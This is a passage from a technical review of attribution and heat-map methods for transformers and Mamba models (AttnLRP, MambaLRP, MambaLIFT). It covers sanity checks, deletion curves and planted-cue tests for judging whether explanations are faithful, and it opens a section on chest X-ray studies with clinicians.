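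One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a set of numbers and divides by their spread. It turns 3 and −3 into 1 and −1, and it does the same to 6 and −6. Since scaling the inputs up or down leaves the output unchanged, Gradient × Input finds that together they contributed nothing. In general, the fraction of relevance that survives is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

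where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

Attention is the other source of error in Gradient × Input, because each token both supplies content and influences the attention weights. The softmax function turns raw match scores into these weights, which are positive and sum to 1. Gradient × Input counts both effects, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues prove that the resulting total is generally wrong. The size of the error depends on how the match scores vary with the tokens' contents.

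Gates cause the doubling described earlier. With signals of 3 and 4, Gradient × Input gives the full output of 12 to each.

### Repairs for transformers

Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) avoids these problems by ignoring most of the network. It multiplies attention matrices, so a token's score depends on the attention weight it received, not on the value it passed on. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, and one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 1, yet rollout ranks the first one higher. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) add that rollout leaves out the feedforward network, and they cite cases in which randomising the attention weights barely changed a model's accuracy.

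In 2021, Chefer and colleagues made rollout specific to a class. For each attention weight, they multiply its gradient for the class by its relevance score and set negative results to zero, then combine the resulting matrices as rollout does. The map for "pneumonia" can now differ from the map for "healthy", but neither map can show evidence against its class. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chefer's group later replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves, which made the maps more faithful in layers where one sequence attends to another.

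Ali, Schnake and colleagues returned to relevance propagation with a method called conservative propagation, which treats the attention weights and the normalising factor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. If the factor is held at 1/3, layer normalisation just multiplies 3 by 1/3 to get 1, and relevance passes through as in a linear layer. The change takes one extra instruction in each attention head and each normalisation layer.

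They tested conservative propagation on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. Starting from a blank input, they restored tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Conservative propagation came first on all nine datasets. On one set of film reviews, it scored 0.908, against 0.847 for Gradient × Input, 0.821 for Chefer's later method, 0.713 for rollout and 0.664 for a random order. Repairing layer normalisation alone gave 0.907, nearly all of the gain, while repairing attention alone gave 0.855.

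A method that holds the attention weights constant assigns no relevance to a token that matters only because it directs attention towards another token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied relevance rules inside the attention blocks but not the feedforward ones.

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. Where the network multiplies attention weights by token values, each side gets half. Softmax gets a new rule,

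$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a match score, $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight and $R'_i$ is the relevance that arrives at that weight. This rule doesn't strictly conserve relevance among the inputs. If every match score is zero, for example, it passes nothing back. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the ground that softmax produces equal weights even from zero inputs, so part of its output belongs to no input in particular.

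The researchers compared methods by replacing parts of the input in the order of each method's ranking, from most to least relevant, and then in reverse. If a ranking is faithful, the class score falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two class-score curves, which is about zero for a random ranking.

| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | LLaMA 2, film reviews |
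|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (Chefer's later method) | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| SHAP by sampling | 4.71 | not run |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 |
| Conservative propagation with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not run |
| AttnLRP, with the γ-rule for images | 6.19 | 2.50 |

The new attention rules clearly improved explanations of the language model. For the vision transformer, they account for only 0.13 of the 3.66 points between conservative propagation and AttnLRP. The other 3.53 come from the γ-rule, which is older than both methods and unrelated to attention. Much of the apparent difficulty in explaining vision transformers was therefore noise that an existing, general rule could reduce. Achtibat and colleagues note that users still need to tune γ for each vision transformer.

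No method clearly leads in the later literature. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance scores with the drop in output when a single word is removed. On BERT and two sets of film reviews, conservative propagation matched these drops better than AttnLRP. They acknowledge that AttnLRP does better when words are removed or restored in sequence. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's split could be better in early ones. The better method may therefore depend on whether the user wants to measure the effect of one word or of many.

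*Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies a different gap, in what its subtitle calls positional attribution. In the conservation test that Ali, Schnake and colleagues ran, the input vectors already combined each word with its position. The scores add up, but they don't separate the word's contribution from that of its position.

### Finding attention inside Mamba

A state space model has no attention matrix to multiply, but one can derive something similar from its equations. Take a layer that keeps half of its running state at each step, adds the new element, and doubles the state to produce its output. With inputs of 4, 2 and 1, the state goes from 4 to $2+2=4$ and then to $2+1=3$, so the third output is 6. Written in terms of the inputs, that output is

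$$y_3=0.5\cdot 4+1\cdot 2+2\cdot 1=6.$$

The numbers 0.5, 1 and 2 play the part of attention weights. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf give the general form,

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\Big)\bar{B}_j,$$

which is the influence of input $j$ on output $i$. The formula multiplies what enters the state at step $j$ by what survives each later step and by what the layer reads out at step $i$. Nothing in this derivation is an approximation. In Mamba, the matrices depend on the input, so each image has its own table of weights, just as it would in a transformer.

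A small vision version of Mamba, however, has 384 tables per layer, one for each channel, whereas a comparable vision transformer has three, one for each attention head. To apply rollout, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf average the tables across channels. Because Mamba doesn't use softmax, its hidden weights can be negative, so a weight of 1 in one channel can cancel a weight of −1 in another. The hidden weights also describe only the state space layer, not the gate that follows it. A second, class-specific version, modelled on Chefer's earlier method, accounts for the gate by taking gradients after it.

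### MambaLRP

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, applied the method of Ali, Schnake and colleagues to Mamba. They ran Gradient × Input, looked for steps that break conservation, and found three:

- The SiLU activation multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the signal. At an input of 2 it outputs 1.76, but Gradient × Input assigns 2.18. The repair treats the multiplier as a constant.
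- In the state space layer, the matrices that control the running state depend on the input. The repair holds them constant at each step, which makes the layer behave like an ordinary linear one.
- The gate doubles relevance. The repair treats half of the product as a constant, so the signals 3 and 4 get 6 each.

The rule for the state space layer matters most. On ImageNet photographs, the full method has a faithfulness score of 4.72. The score drops to 4.62 without the SiLU rule, to 4.02 without the gate rule, and to 0.14 without the state space rule, which is hardly better than random. This is good evidence that the architecture needed its own explanation rules, and that a general-purpose gradient map would have misled anyone who relied on it.

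Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation on a 130-million-parameter language model and on Vim-S, a vision model, by plotting the sum of the scores against the output for each example. The sums from Gradient × Input were far from the output. Those from MambaLRP were much closer, and the remaining gap was probably due to constant terms in the layers. They also ran a test with a known answer, in which a larger Mamba model had to retrieve a passkey from a long run of filler sentences. The model found it, and MambaLRP's highest-scoring tokens were where the passkey was.

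### MambaLIFT

VMamba, another version of Mamba for images, scans each image in four directions. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint still awaiting peer review, presents an explanation method for it. The method divides up the change in the class score between a reference image, such as random noise, and the real image, rather than the score itself. Constant terms are the same for both images, so they cancel and cannot absorb relevance.

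Using differences also lets MambaLIFT credit the signals that control the running state, which MambaLRP treats as constants. Suppose a product $ab$ changes from $1\cdot 2=2$ to $3\cdot 5=15$. The change of 13 consists of 4 from raising $a$ alone, 3 from raising $b$ alone, and 6 that appears only when both rise. MambaLIFT splits the joint part equally, so $a$ gets 7 and $b$ gets 6. For two factors, these are the Shapley values. Mamba multiplies three signals when a new element enters the state, and a similar rule divides the joint effects among the three.

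On the tiny and base versions of VMamba, MambaLIFT's scores match their target to within about one part in five million. MambaLRP's scores typically miss theirs by 31 per cent on the tiny version and 19 per cent on the base version. Kakati and Puhan point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to MambaLRP, because VMamba has more constant terms than the model MambaLRP was designed on.

The table below gives the faithfulness scores. Kakati and Puhan measured theirs on 1,000 photographs that they had not used to tune the methods. Scores can be compared only within a column.

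| Method | Vim-S | VMamba tiny | VMamba base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients (noise references for VMamba) | 1.22 | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 2.43 | not run | not run |
| Hidden attention, class-specific | 2.68 | not run | not run |
| Relevance propagation with the repair for normalisation only | 2.55 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| MambaLRP | 4.72 | 3.88 | 3.72 |
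| MambaLIFT | not run | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLRP's results on VMamba may be the most valuable in the table, because a rival team tested the method on a model its inventors did not use. It still did far better than the general-purpose methods. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is small and depends on how the test hides pixels. When Kakati and Puhan blurred the pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour, they found the two methods equivalent on the base model and could show only that MambaLIFT was no worse on the tiny one.

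The improvement also makes the maps slower to compute. On the tiny model, a MambaLRP map takes 0.056 seconds and a MambaLIFT map takes between 3.2 and 8.7 seconds, depending on available memory. That delay might be acceptable for a single disputed scan, but probably not for every scan in a busy department.

### Does conservation matter?

A rule that gave each of 196 patches 1/196 of the class score would conserve relevance perfectly but explain nothing. Conservation requires only that the patches' relevance scores add up to the class score, and many different assignments meet that requirement.

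You, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which an arbitrary choice, the order of multiplication, changes the explanation. A network multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule that splits products equally gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but the third input scores highest in the first set and the first input scores highest in the second. The function is the same, so at least one set of scores must reflect the code rather than the function. The researchers confirmed the effect in a small attention network without softmax, where the two orders of multiplication gave different scores for the same images of digits.

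Splitting the product among all three inputs at once would give each 8, which removes the arbitrariness here. Kakati and Puhan found that grouping the factors in pairs made little difference in VMamba, with rank correlations above 0.99 between the resulting maps. Other choices mattered much more. The map made with a black reference image and the map made with one in the average colour had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although both conserved relevance.

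You, Zeng and colleagues prefer to judge the scores by removing one input at a time. Setting any of the three inputs to zero lowers the output by 24. As with the combined features discussed earlier, no scores can both match these drops and add up to the output, so a user has to decide which goal matters.

The VMamba results suggest that exact conservation adds little to faithfulness and that reducing noise helps more, as it did with the vision transformer. MambaLRP's scores missed exact conservation by 19 per cent on the base model, yet its faithfulness was within 0.1 of MambaLIFT's. MambaLIFT conserves relevance with or without the γ-rule, which reduces noise, but the rule raised its faithfulness from 2.79 to 4.10 on the images used for tuning.

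Conservation is more useful for finding faults. By looking for places where relevance disappears or doubles, Ali, Schnake and colleagues traced a fault to layer normalisation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced one to the state space layer. In both cases, the repair improved results on a separate test of faithfulness. But conservation doesn't reveal every fault. Kakati and Puhan deliberately put four errors into their program, and one of them, a wrong derivative, left conservation intact. They caught it by checking whether the scores approached the ordinary gradient for very small changes.

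### Tools for reading internal representations

Other tools analyze a network's internal vectors instead of scoring its input. A probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors to test whether they contain, say, a patient's sex. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few recurring features. Circuit analysis traces how particular units pass information to one another. Probes and sparse autoencoders don't inherently require attention, and a Mamba model has a vector at every position, just as a transformer does. Circuit analysis often uses attention heads as its units, so applying it to Mamba would require a substitute, possibly the hidden attention matrices.

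A convincing test of whether the results are as reliable would be to change the internal part that a tool identifies and check that the output changes as predicted. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite one study of how well interpretability tools designed for transformers work on Mamba, but their own experiments cover only attribution. Achtibat and colleagues tried a similar intervention on a transformer, Phi-1.5, after AttnLRP pointed to one neuron associated with cold and another with sweets. They switched off the first and strongly amplified the second, and the model then completed a sentence about where ice bears live with a candy store. The result fits their reading of the neurons, though strongly amplifying a neuron may show what it can do rather than what it normally does.

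Kakati and Puhan compared the relevance assigned to each internal mechanism in VMamba with the effect of resetting that mechanism to its reference value. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the running state and −0.11 for the memory carried forward. With noise images as references, memory received 30 per cent of the relevance across the whole network. Resetting it should therefore have lowered the class score, but on average it raised the score by 29 per cent of the difference that the method was explaining. Treating these internal shares as causal would therefore have given the wrong direction for memory's effect. Nobody ran the same test on a transformer, so the result doesn't show that state space models resist such tools more than transformers do.

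### How long each architecture waited

The transformer appeared in 2017. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used relevance propagation to measure the importance of attention heads, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. Rollout followed in 2020 and Chefer's methods in 2021. Conservative propagation, which corrected how relevance passes through both attention and layer normalisation, came out in February 2022, almost five years after the transformer. Achtibat and colleagues submitted AttnLRP on 8 February 2024.

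Explanation methods arrived much sooner for Mamba than for transformers. Gu and Dao published Mamba in December 2023, the hidden attention paper followed in March 2024, and MambaLRP in June 2024. The shorter delay makes sense, since MambaLRP reused an approach that had taken years to work out for transformers. But applications came even sooner. The hidden attention paper, in which Ali, Zimerman and Wolf offered what they called the first set of tools for interpreting Mamba, already cited seven papers on its use in medical imaging. These were research papers, not hospital systems, but they show that people will build medical models before anyone knows how to explain them.

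Users can also be slow to hear about a tool. In October 2025, sixteen months after MambaLRP appeared, *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* still described a lack of dedicated tools for Mamba. A paper's claim that nobody can explain its architecture is worth checking against methods published since.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to end the wait for new methods by attaching propagation rules to basic operations instead of whole architectures. Training software already records every operation a network performs, and the program follows that record backwards. When it can't yet calculate a share, it records the steps it will need and continues. A new architecture made of familiar operations would then need no new method. Researchers might still have to work out which of the two signals in a new kind of gate deserves the credit, because a rule for multiplication does not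 determine that. And since the program follows the recorded operations, it would presumably also have the problem of 2 × 3 × 4.

Suzuki and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to whole attention and feedforward blocks, which avoids the need for rules for individual operations. They object that AttnLRP must be redesigned whenever the model or its implementation changes. Their method instead needs a baseline for each block, and on BERT the attention baseline most influenced whether the blocks' scores agreed with those for the whole layer. So far they have used the method to study how information flows within layers, not to explain a final output such as a diagnosis.

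The delay does not affect occlusion, which engineers could have used on a Mamba model from the first day.

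## Experiments that test whether an explanation method fails on a given network

To show that an architecture makes an explanation method fail, an experimenter needs evidence that the method's map misrepresents what the network computed and that the same method does better on a different architecture. Conservation tests can reveal faults in a method but can't establish either point. Researchers mostly use three other designs: replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, planting a cue whose role they know, or removing parts of the image in order of their rank on the map.

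### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained weights with random numbers and checked whether the heat maps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show how the trained network recognised, for example, a bird. In the main version of the test, they randomised one more block at each step, working from the output back towards the input. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Accuracy was over 95 per cent on the training images but at chance on new ones.

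Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed because their maps hardly changed even when no trained weights were left. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible, and the old and new maps looked similar if one ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the rank correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

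A gradient map can outline an object even when the network's filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a tiny network that applies one 3-by-3 filter, then ReLU, then sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine units around that pixel are active. In a uniform region, all nine are active or all nine are inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. An edge detector, which contains no trained model, also produced pictures much like some of the heat maps. A heat map that clearly outlines an organ is therefore weak evidence that the network used the organ.

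This test's results are easy to overinterpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared it with a test that hides the top-ranked regions of the image, and got sharply different results. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the other.

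In a randomisation test, a method that produces pure noise gets the best possible score for changing, because two maps of noise have nothing in common. A faithful method can also score badly, because randomising a layer may barely change the network. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed the layer through a skip connection. A faithful map should therefore hardly change. Strongly activated regions also tend to stay important after randomisation. Binder and colleagues proved that if two groups contain the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing the other in a unit with random weights.

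The skip connections matter when comparing architectures because vision transformers and ResNets have them and VGG16 does not. The same randomisation could leave a transformer's map more intact than VGG16's because it left more of the transformer itself intact. A tester should therefore confirm that the class scores have changed before checking whether the map has.

Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two ways of drawing the random weights, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the way of drawing them affected the results. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method passes or fails but should not be used to rank methods that pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, likewise treats a pass as the bare minimum. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws a stronger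 conclusion. It randomised a transformer variant called HiT, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. However, the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which can also be true of unfaithful maps.

### Planting a cue

We rarely know which parts of an image a network used, or therefore what the correct map would look like. To create a case where this can be known, an experimenter can plant a cue in the training images that predicts the label, such as a small letter in the corner of every scan with pneumonia. If the network learns to rely on the letter, a faithful map must highlight it. The hidden cube in the brain-scan study and the passkey in the Mamba experiment worked on the same principle.

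*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a stricter design, which puts two objects in every image and lets only one of them determine the label. On one set of images, one network learned to name a shape and another to name a digit. The correct map of each image therefore depends on the network, so a method that only outlines objects fails. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation's failure in 2018 may therefore be partly due to the photographs used, since a trained network and a random one can both respond to the outline of a picture's one main object.

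In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a bright pixel to the top-left corner of test images of one class. No training image had such a pixel, so they reasoned that the network could not have learned to use it and that any attribution map highlighting it was wrong. They tested Integrated Gradients, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME, and several of these methods moved credit from the object to the pixel.

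This reasoning has a gap, because a network can respond to features that were absent from its training data, and a map that shows such a response is correct. If the network ignored the bright pixel, occlusion would give that pixel a score of exactly zero. Any other score means that the output changed. Before counting a highlighted cue as an error, a tester has to remove it and confirm that the output stays the same.

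When the cue is planted in training, the tester needs to check the opposite, that removing the letter lowers the output. If it doesn't, the network learned to detect the disease without the letter, and an accurate map would not highlight it. This version also requires training a new network, which is acceptable for testing a claim about an architecture but provides less evidence about a deployed system, whose weights are different.

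Once the check is done, a map can be scored by the share of its brightness that falls on the letter. Suppose the letter covers 2 of 196 patches, or 1 per cent of the image. A map with 40 per cent of its brightness there has located the cue, and one with 1 per cent has not. A pass is still limited evidence, because a small bright letter is about the easiest cue to locate. A method that locates it every time might fail on diffuse lung disease.

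### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve needs no planted cue or new training. The tester removes the patches that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score falls quickly. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order until the image is complete. The score should then rise quickly if the ranking is faithful.

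In an invented example, the tester removes 10 per cent of the patches at each of four steps:

| Patches removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, map's order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Class score, random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. If we treat the four steps as one unit of length and join the points with straight lines, the area for the map's order is

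$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(\frac{0.90}{2}+0.60+0.35+0.20+\frac{0.10}{2}\Big)\approx 0.41,$$

and the same sum for the random order gives about 0.80. The map's order is much better than chance, so the map contains real information about what this network relied on. (If the tester went on until no patches were left, the two curves would have to meet.)

The curve depends only on the order of the patches. A map that scored the top two patches 100 and 1 would produce the same curve as one that scored them 2 and 1. An accurate map can also produce a poor curve when the evidence in the image is redundant. If a network detects pneumonia in both lungs and either lung is enough for a high score, removing the patches in one lung changes the score little.

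### Missing patches affect networks differently

Hiding patches also makes a picture unusual, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Networks with different architectures may tolerate this differently, in which case a difference between their curves reflects the networks rather than the explanations.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second network is easily disrupted by grey patches. In random order its scores are 0.90, 0.42, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10, an area of 0.31. In the map's order they are 0.90, 0.32, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.10, an area of 0.26. The map's area is only 0.05 below the random-order area, compared with 0.39 below on the first network. Comparing only the map's areas, 0.26 against 0.41, would wrongly suggest that the method works better on the second network.

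Subtracting the random baseline is therefore essential, but it can mislead in the other direction. Almost any removal sharply lowers the second network's score, so even a perfect ranking could gain little over a random one. A tester can estimate the largest possible gain by searching for the order that lowers the score fastest. If the best order found has an area of 0.36 on the first network and 0.25 on the second, the map achieves 88 per cent of the possible gain on the first and 83 per cent on the second, and the apparent difference mostly disappears. When the possible gain is as small as 0.06, though, a little noise can change that percentage a lot.

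Researchers have tried to make the altered images less strange. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with the same regions from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. They concede that the resulting images are still partly implausible and that different replacements give different measurements. For example, MambaLIFT's small advantage over MambaLRP on the larger network vanished under blurring. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on images with the top-ranked pixels already removed. This makes the gaps familiar to the network, but the test then measures the retrained network instead of the original.

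*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that an altered image can produce the expected output without testing what it is supposed to test. With no restrictions, an optimiser could make an all-black input yield the target class in 92.8 to 100 per cent of cases on five convolutional networks, and in 99.5 per cent on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. An explanation map optimised for output tests may therefore succeed by activating pathways that the original image never used. One of the paper's restrictions cut the rate to 0.1 per cent on all six networks. The paper also checks whether the prediction for the altered image still depends on the internal parts that supported the original prediction. This check separated the explanation methods less strongly on DeiT-Small, so how well it works may depend on the architecture.

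### What comparisons across architectures have found

Few studies have run the same faithfulness test on convolutional networks, transformers and state space models. (Stefani and colleagues' comparison with human gaze covered all three, but it tested plausibility.) *Less is More* (2025) did so, using deletion and insertion on ResNet-101, two large vision transformers, Vision Mamba and MambaVision. Its method treats the network as a black box and selects a small set of image regions. On convolutional networks, the paper reports improvements of 34.5 per cent in deletion and 47.0 per cent in insertion over HSIC-Attribution, another perturbation method, and it concludes that its method carries over well to the other architectures. The study compares methods within each network, so it doesn't show whether Mamba models are harder to explain than ResNets, but it does show that both the test and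 a perturbation method run on all three kinds of network.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods but no state space model. It ran 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 photographs, and fixed the layer for each network instead of searching for the best one. The table gives its results for Grad-CAM on six of the networks. The second column is the share of images in which the map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object, and the third is the share of the map's brightness on the object itself. The last column, the faithfulness estimate, measures how well the map's scores agree with the changes in output when pixels are hidden.

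| Network | Brightest point in box (chance: 0.61) | Brightness on object (chance: 0.18) | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 (plain vision transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.052 |
| MaxViT-S (windows and a global grid) | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.093 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.149 |
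| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.114 |

Grad-CAM located objects well on most of the networks but did no better than about chance on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form that omits the softmax and takes less compute. Grad-CAM is still well defined on this network, which has a 7-by-7 feature map like Swin's. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole image. As evidence, they report that activations in the last layer vary about half as much from place to place as in Swin.

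This architecture may defeat Grad-CAM, but the first two measures only test whether the map points at the object, and a network can use the background. On EfficientViT-B2, Integrated Gradients and LIME put their brightest point in the box for 90 per cent of the images, and occlusion did so for 88 per cent. This suggests that the network does use the object and that Grad-CAM misreports it. The faithfulness estimates suggest otherwise, since Grad-CAM ranks third of the eleven methods on EfficientViT-B2 but has a negative score on MaxViT-S, where its brightest point was always in the box. This evidence is weak because the differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). It is still unclear whether Grad-CAM is unfaithful on EfficientViT-B2 or only looks wrong.

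Nishankar and colleagues also compared how the eight networks ranked the methods by the box measure. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings, and fell to 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measure. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored 0.92 or more, so small differences decide their order. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

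Attention rollout and AttnLRP were deliberately scored only on the plain vision transformer. Rollout needs a class token and a global attention matrix, which none of the other networks has. AttnLRP's released software has no rules for the other forms of attention and would have fallen back on a generic method, so reporting those scores would have made missing rules look like a failure of AttnLRP. *HiLRP* (2026) identifies the same gap in relevance propagation, which lacks rules for operations such as merging patches and shifting windows. It tested 14 methods across 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

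Both studies found that a popular measure called faithfulness correlation did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. It is calculated by hiding random sets of pixels and correlating the change in output with the total score of the hidden pixels. In Nishankar and colleagues' data, every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test for any difference between the methods gave p = 0.57. Their program hid 224 pixels at a time, about 0.4 per cent of the image, which may be too few to change the output much. The measure can still be useful in some cases. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, improved Chefer's later method and measured gains of 9.7 to 43.0 per cent on faithfulness correlation, but only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent on pixel flipping, a form of deletion.

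The size of an improvement depends heavily on the measure. Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, found that even measures of the same property agreed very little on a single vision transformer, and they argue against averaging such measures into one score. A claim that an explanation method is incompatible with a network is therefore weak if it rests on one measure.

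### A procedure for testing a claim

The designs complement one another, and a tester can combine them in a sequence that starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Run occlusion, with at least two ways of filling the hidden patches. This shows which regions the output depends on. It took Nishankar and colleagues 11 seconds per image, so 300 images would take less than an hour.
2. Check that gradients exist. Compute the gradient of the class score at the intended layer for a few images, and confirm that it is available and not zero everywhere. A zero gradient usually means that the user chose the wrong layer, as with the last block of a vision transformer that reads the class token.
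3. Fix the layer and all other settings in advance, including the baseline and the treatment of negative scores. Kakati and Puhan chose theirs on 1,000 images and used another 1,000 for the final comparison. They also tuned on the tiny version of VMamba and applied the settings unchanged to the base version.
4. Randomise the weights from the output backwards. Confirm that the class scores have changed, then record only whether the map changes too.
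5. Measure deletion against a random baseline, using several random orders and the same images for each. Repeat it with a second way of filling the patches.
6. Plant a cue in the training data of a new copy of the network. Confirm that the copy relies on the cue, then measure how much of the map falls on it.
7. Repeat everything on a matched convolutional network, with the same training images and a similar size and accuracy.

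The third step matters because small choices can change a result a lot. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM's maps changed when they slightly altered the image. On the plain vision transformer, they got 1.94 with a standard software library and 0.27 with their own minimal version. A tester who could choose between the two after seeing the results could report the method as either unstable or stable.

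Kakati and Puhan's statistical analysis is a good example to follow for the fifth step. Kakati and Puhan compared methods image by image with a paired test, which removes the variation between easy and hard images, and corrected for testing two networks. Comparing architectures also requires several separately trained copies of each, because two copies of one architecture can learn to use different evidence.

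### How to read the outcomes

| Network in question | Matched convolutional network | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The architecture, for this method |
| Fails | Fails | A defective method or a faulty test |
| Passes | Passes | No sign of incompatibility |
| Passes | Fails | A problem with the method or the control, but not with the architecture in question |

A failure on one network suggests an architectural cause but doesn't prove it, because no two networks differ only in architecture. The case is stronger if the failure recurs across several trained copies and sizes, and stronger still if someone can identify the operation responsible and fix the problem. The work on Mamba did this by repairing the rule for the state space layer.

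Which step fails also matters. If occlusion produces a map that beats random deletion, the broad claim that nothing can explain the network is already false, whatever happens in the later steps. A failure at the second step points to a software barrier or a missing definition, which an engineer may be able to fix in an afternoon. Only the fourth, fifth and sixth steps can reveal an unfaithful result. Failure to locate a cue that the network demonstrably uses is stronger evidence of this than a poor deletion curve, which has several other possible causes.

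By this standard, the evidence against Grad-CAM on EfficientViT is incomplete. The gradients exist, Nishankar and colleagues fixed the layer, and a convolutional network did well under the same conditions. But the two networks were not matched for size, and the study includes no weight randomisation, deletion curve or planted cue. The procedure would also suit the lung cancer model discussed earlier. Agreement with regions outlined by clinicians cannot replace any of the steps, because it measures plausibility.

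A failure of one tool says nothing about the others. On Vim-S, for example, Gradient × Input failed where MambaLRP succeeded.

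## Studies with clinicians: what heat maps add and what their absence costs

How much clinicians lose without a usable heat map depends on how much heat maps help when one is available. Some researchers compare heat maps with regions that experts have marked on the same images. Others give clinicians AI advice with or without an explanation and count the correct diagnoses. The comparisons are cheaper to run, but only the experiments with clinicians show whether a heat map improves their decisions.

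### Heat maps compared with experts' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how closely heat maps match radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, as the reference. Three others outlined the same findings separately, which showed how well experts agree. The researchers then ran seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, on convolutional networks trained to detect the findings.

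They used two scores, intersection over union and hit rate. Intersection over union is the area two outlines share divided by the total area covered by either one. If a lesion covers 10 cells and the heat map highlights those 10 and 30 others, the score is 10/40, or 0.25. The hit rate is more lenient, since a map counts as a hit if its brightest point falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap was on average 27 per cent worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29 per cent worse. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76 and 66 per cent. The maps had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation (fluid-filled lung) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). The radiologists' own scores were modest, and their best overlap for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

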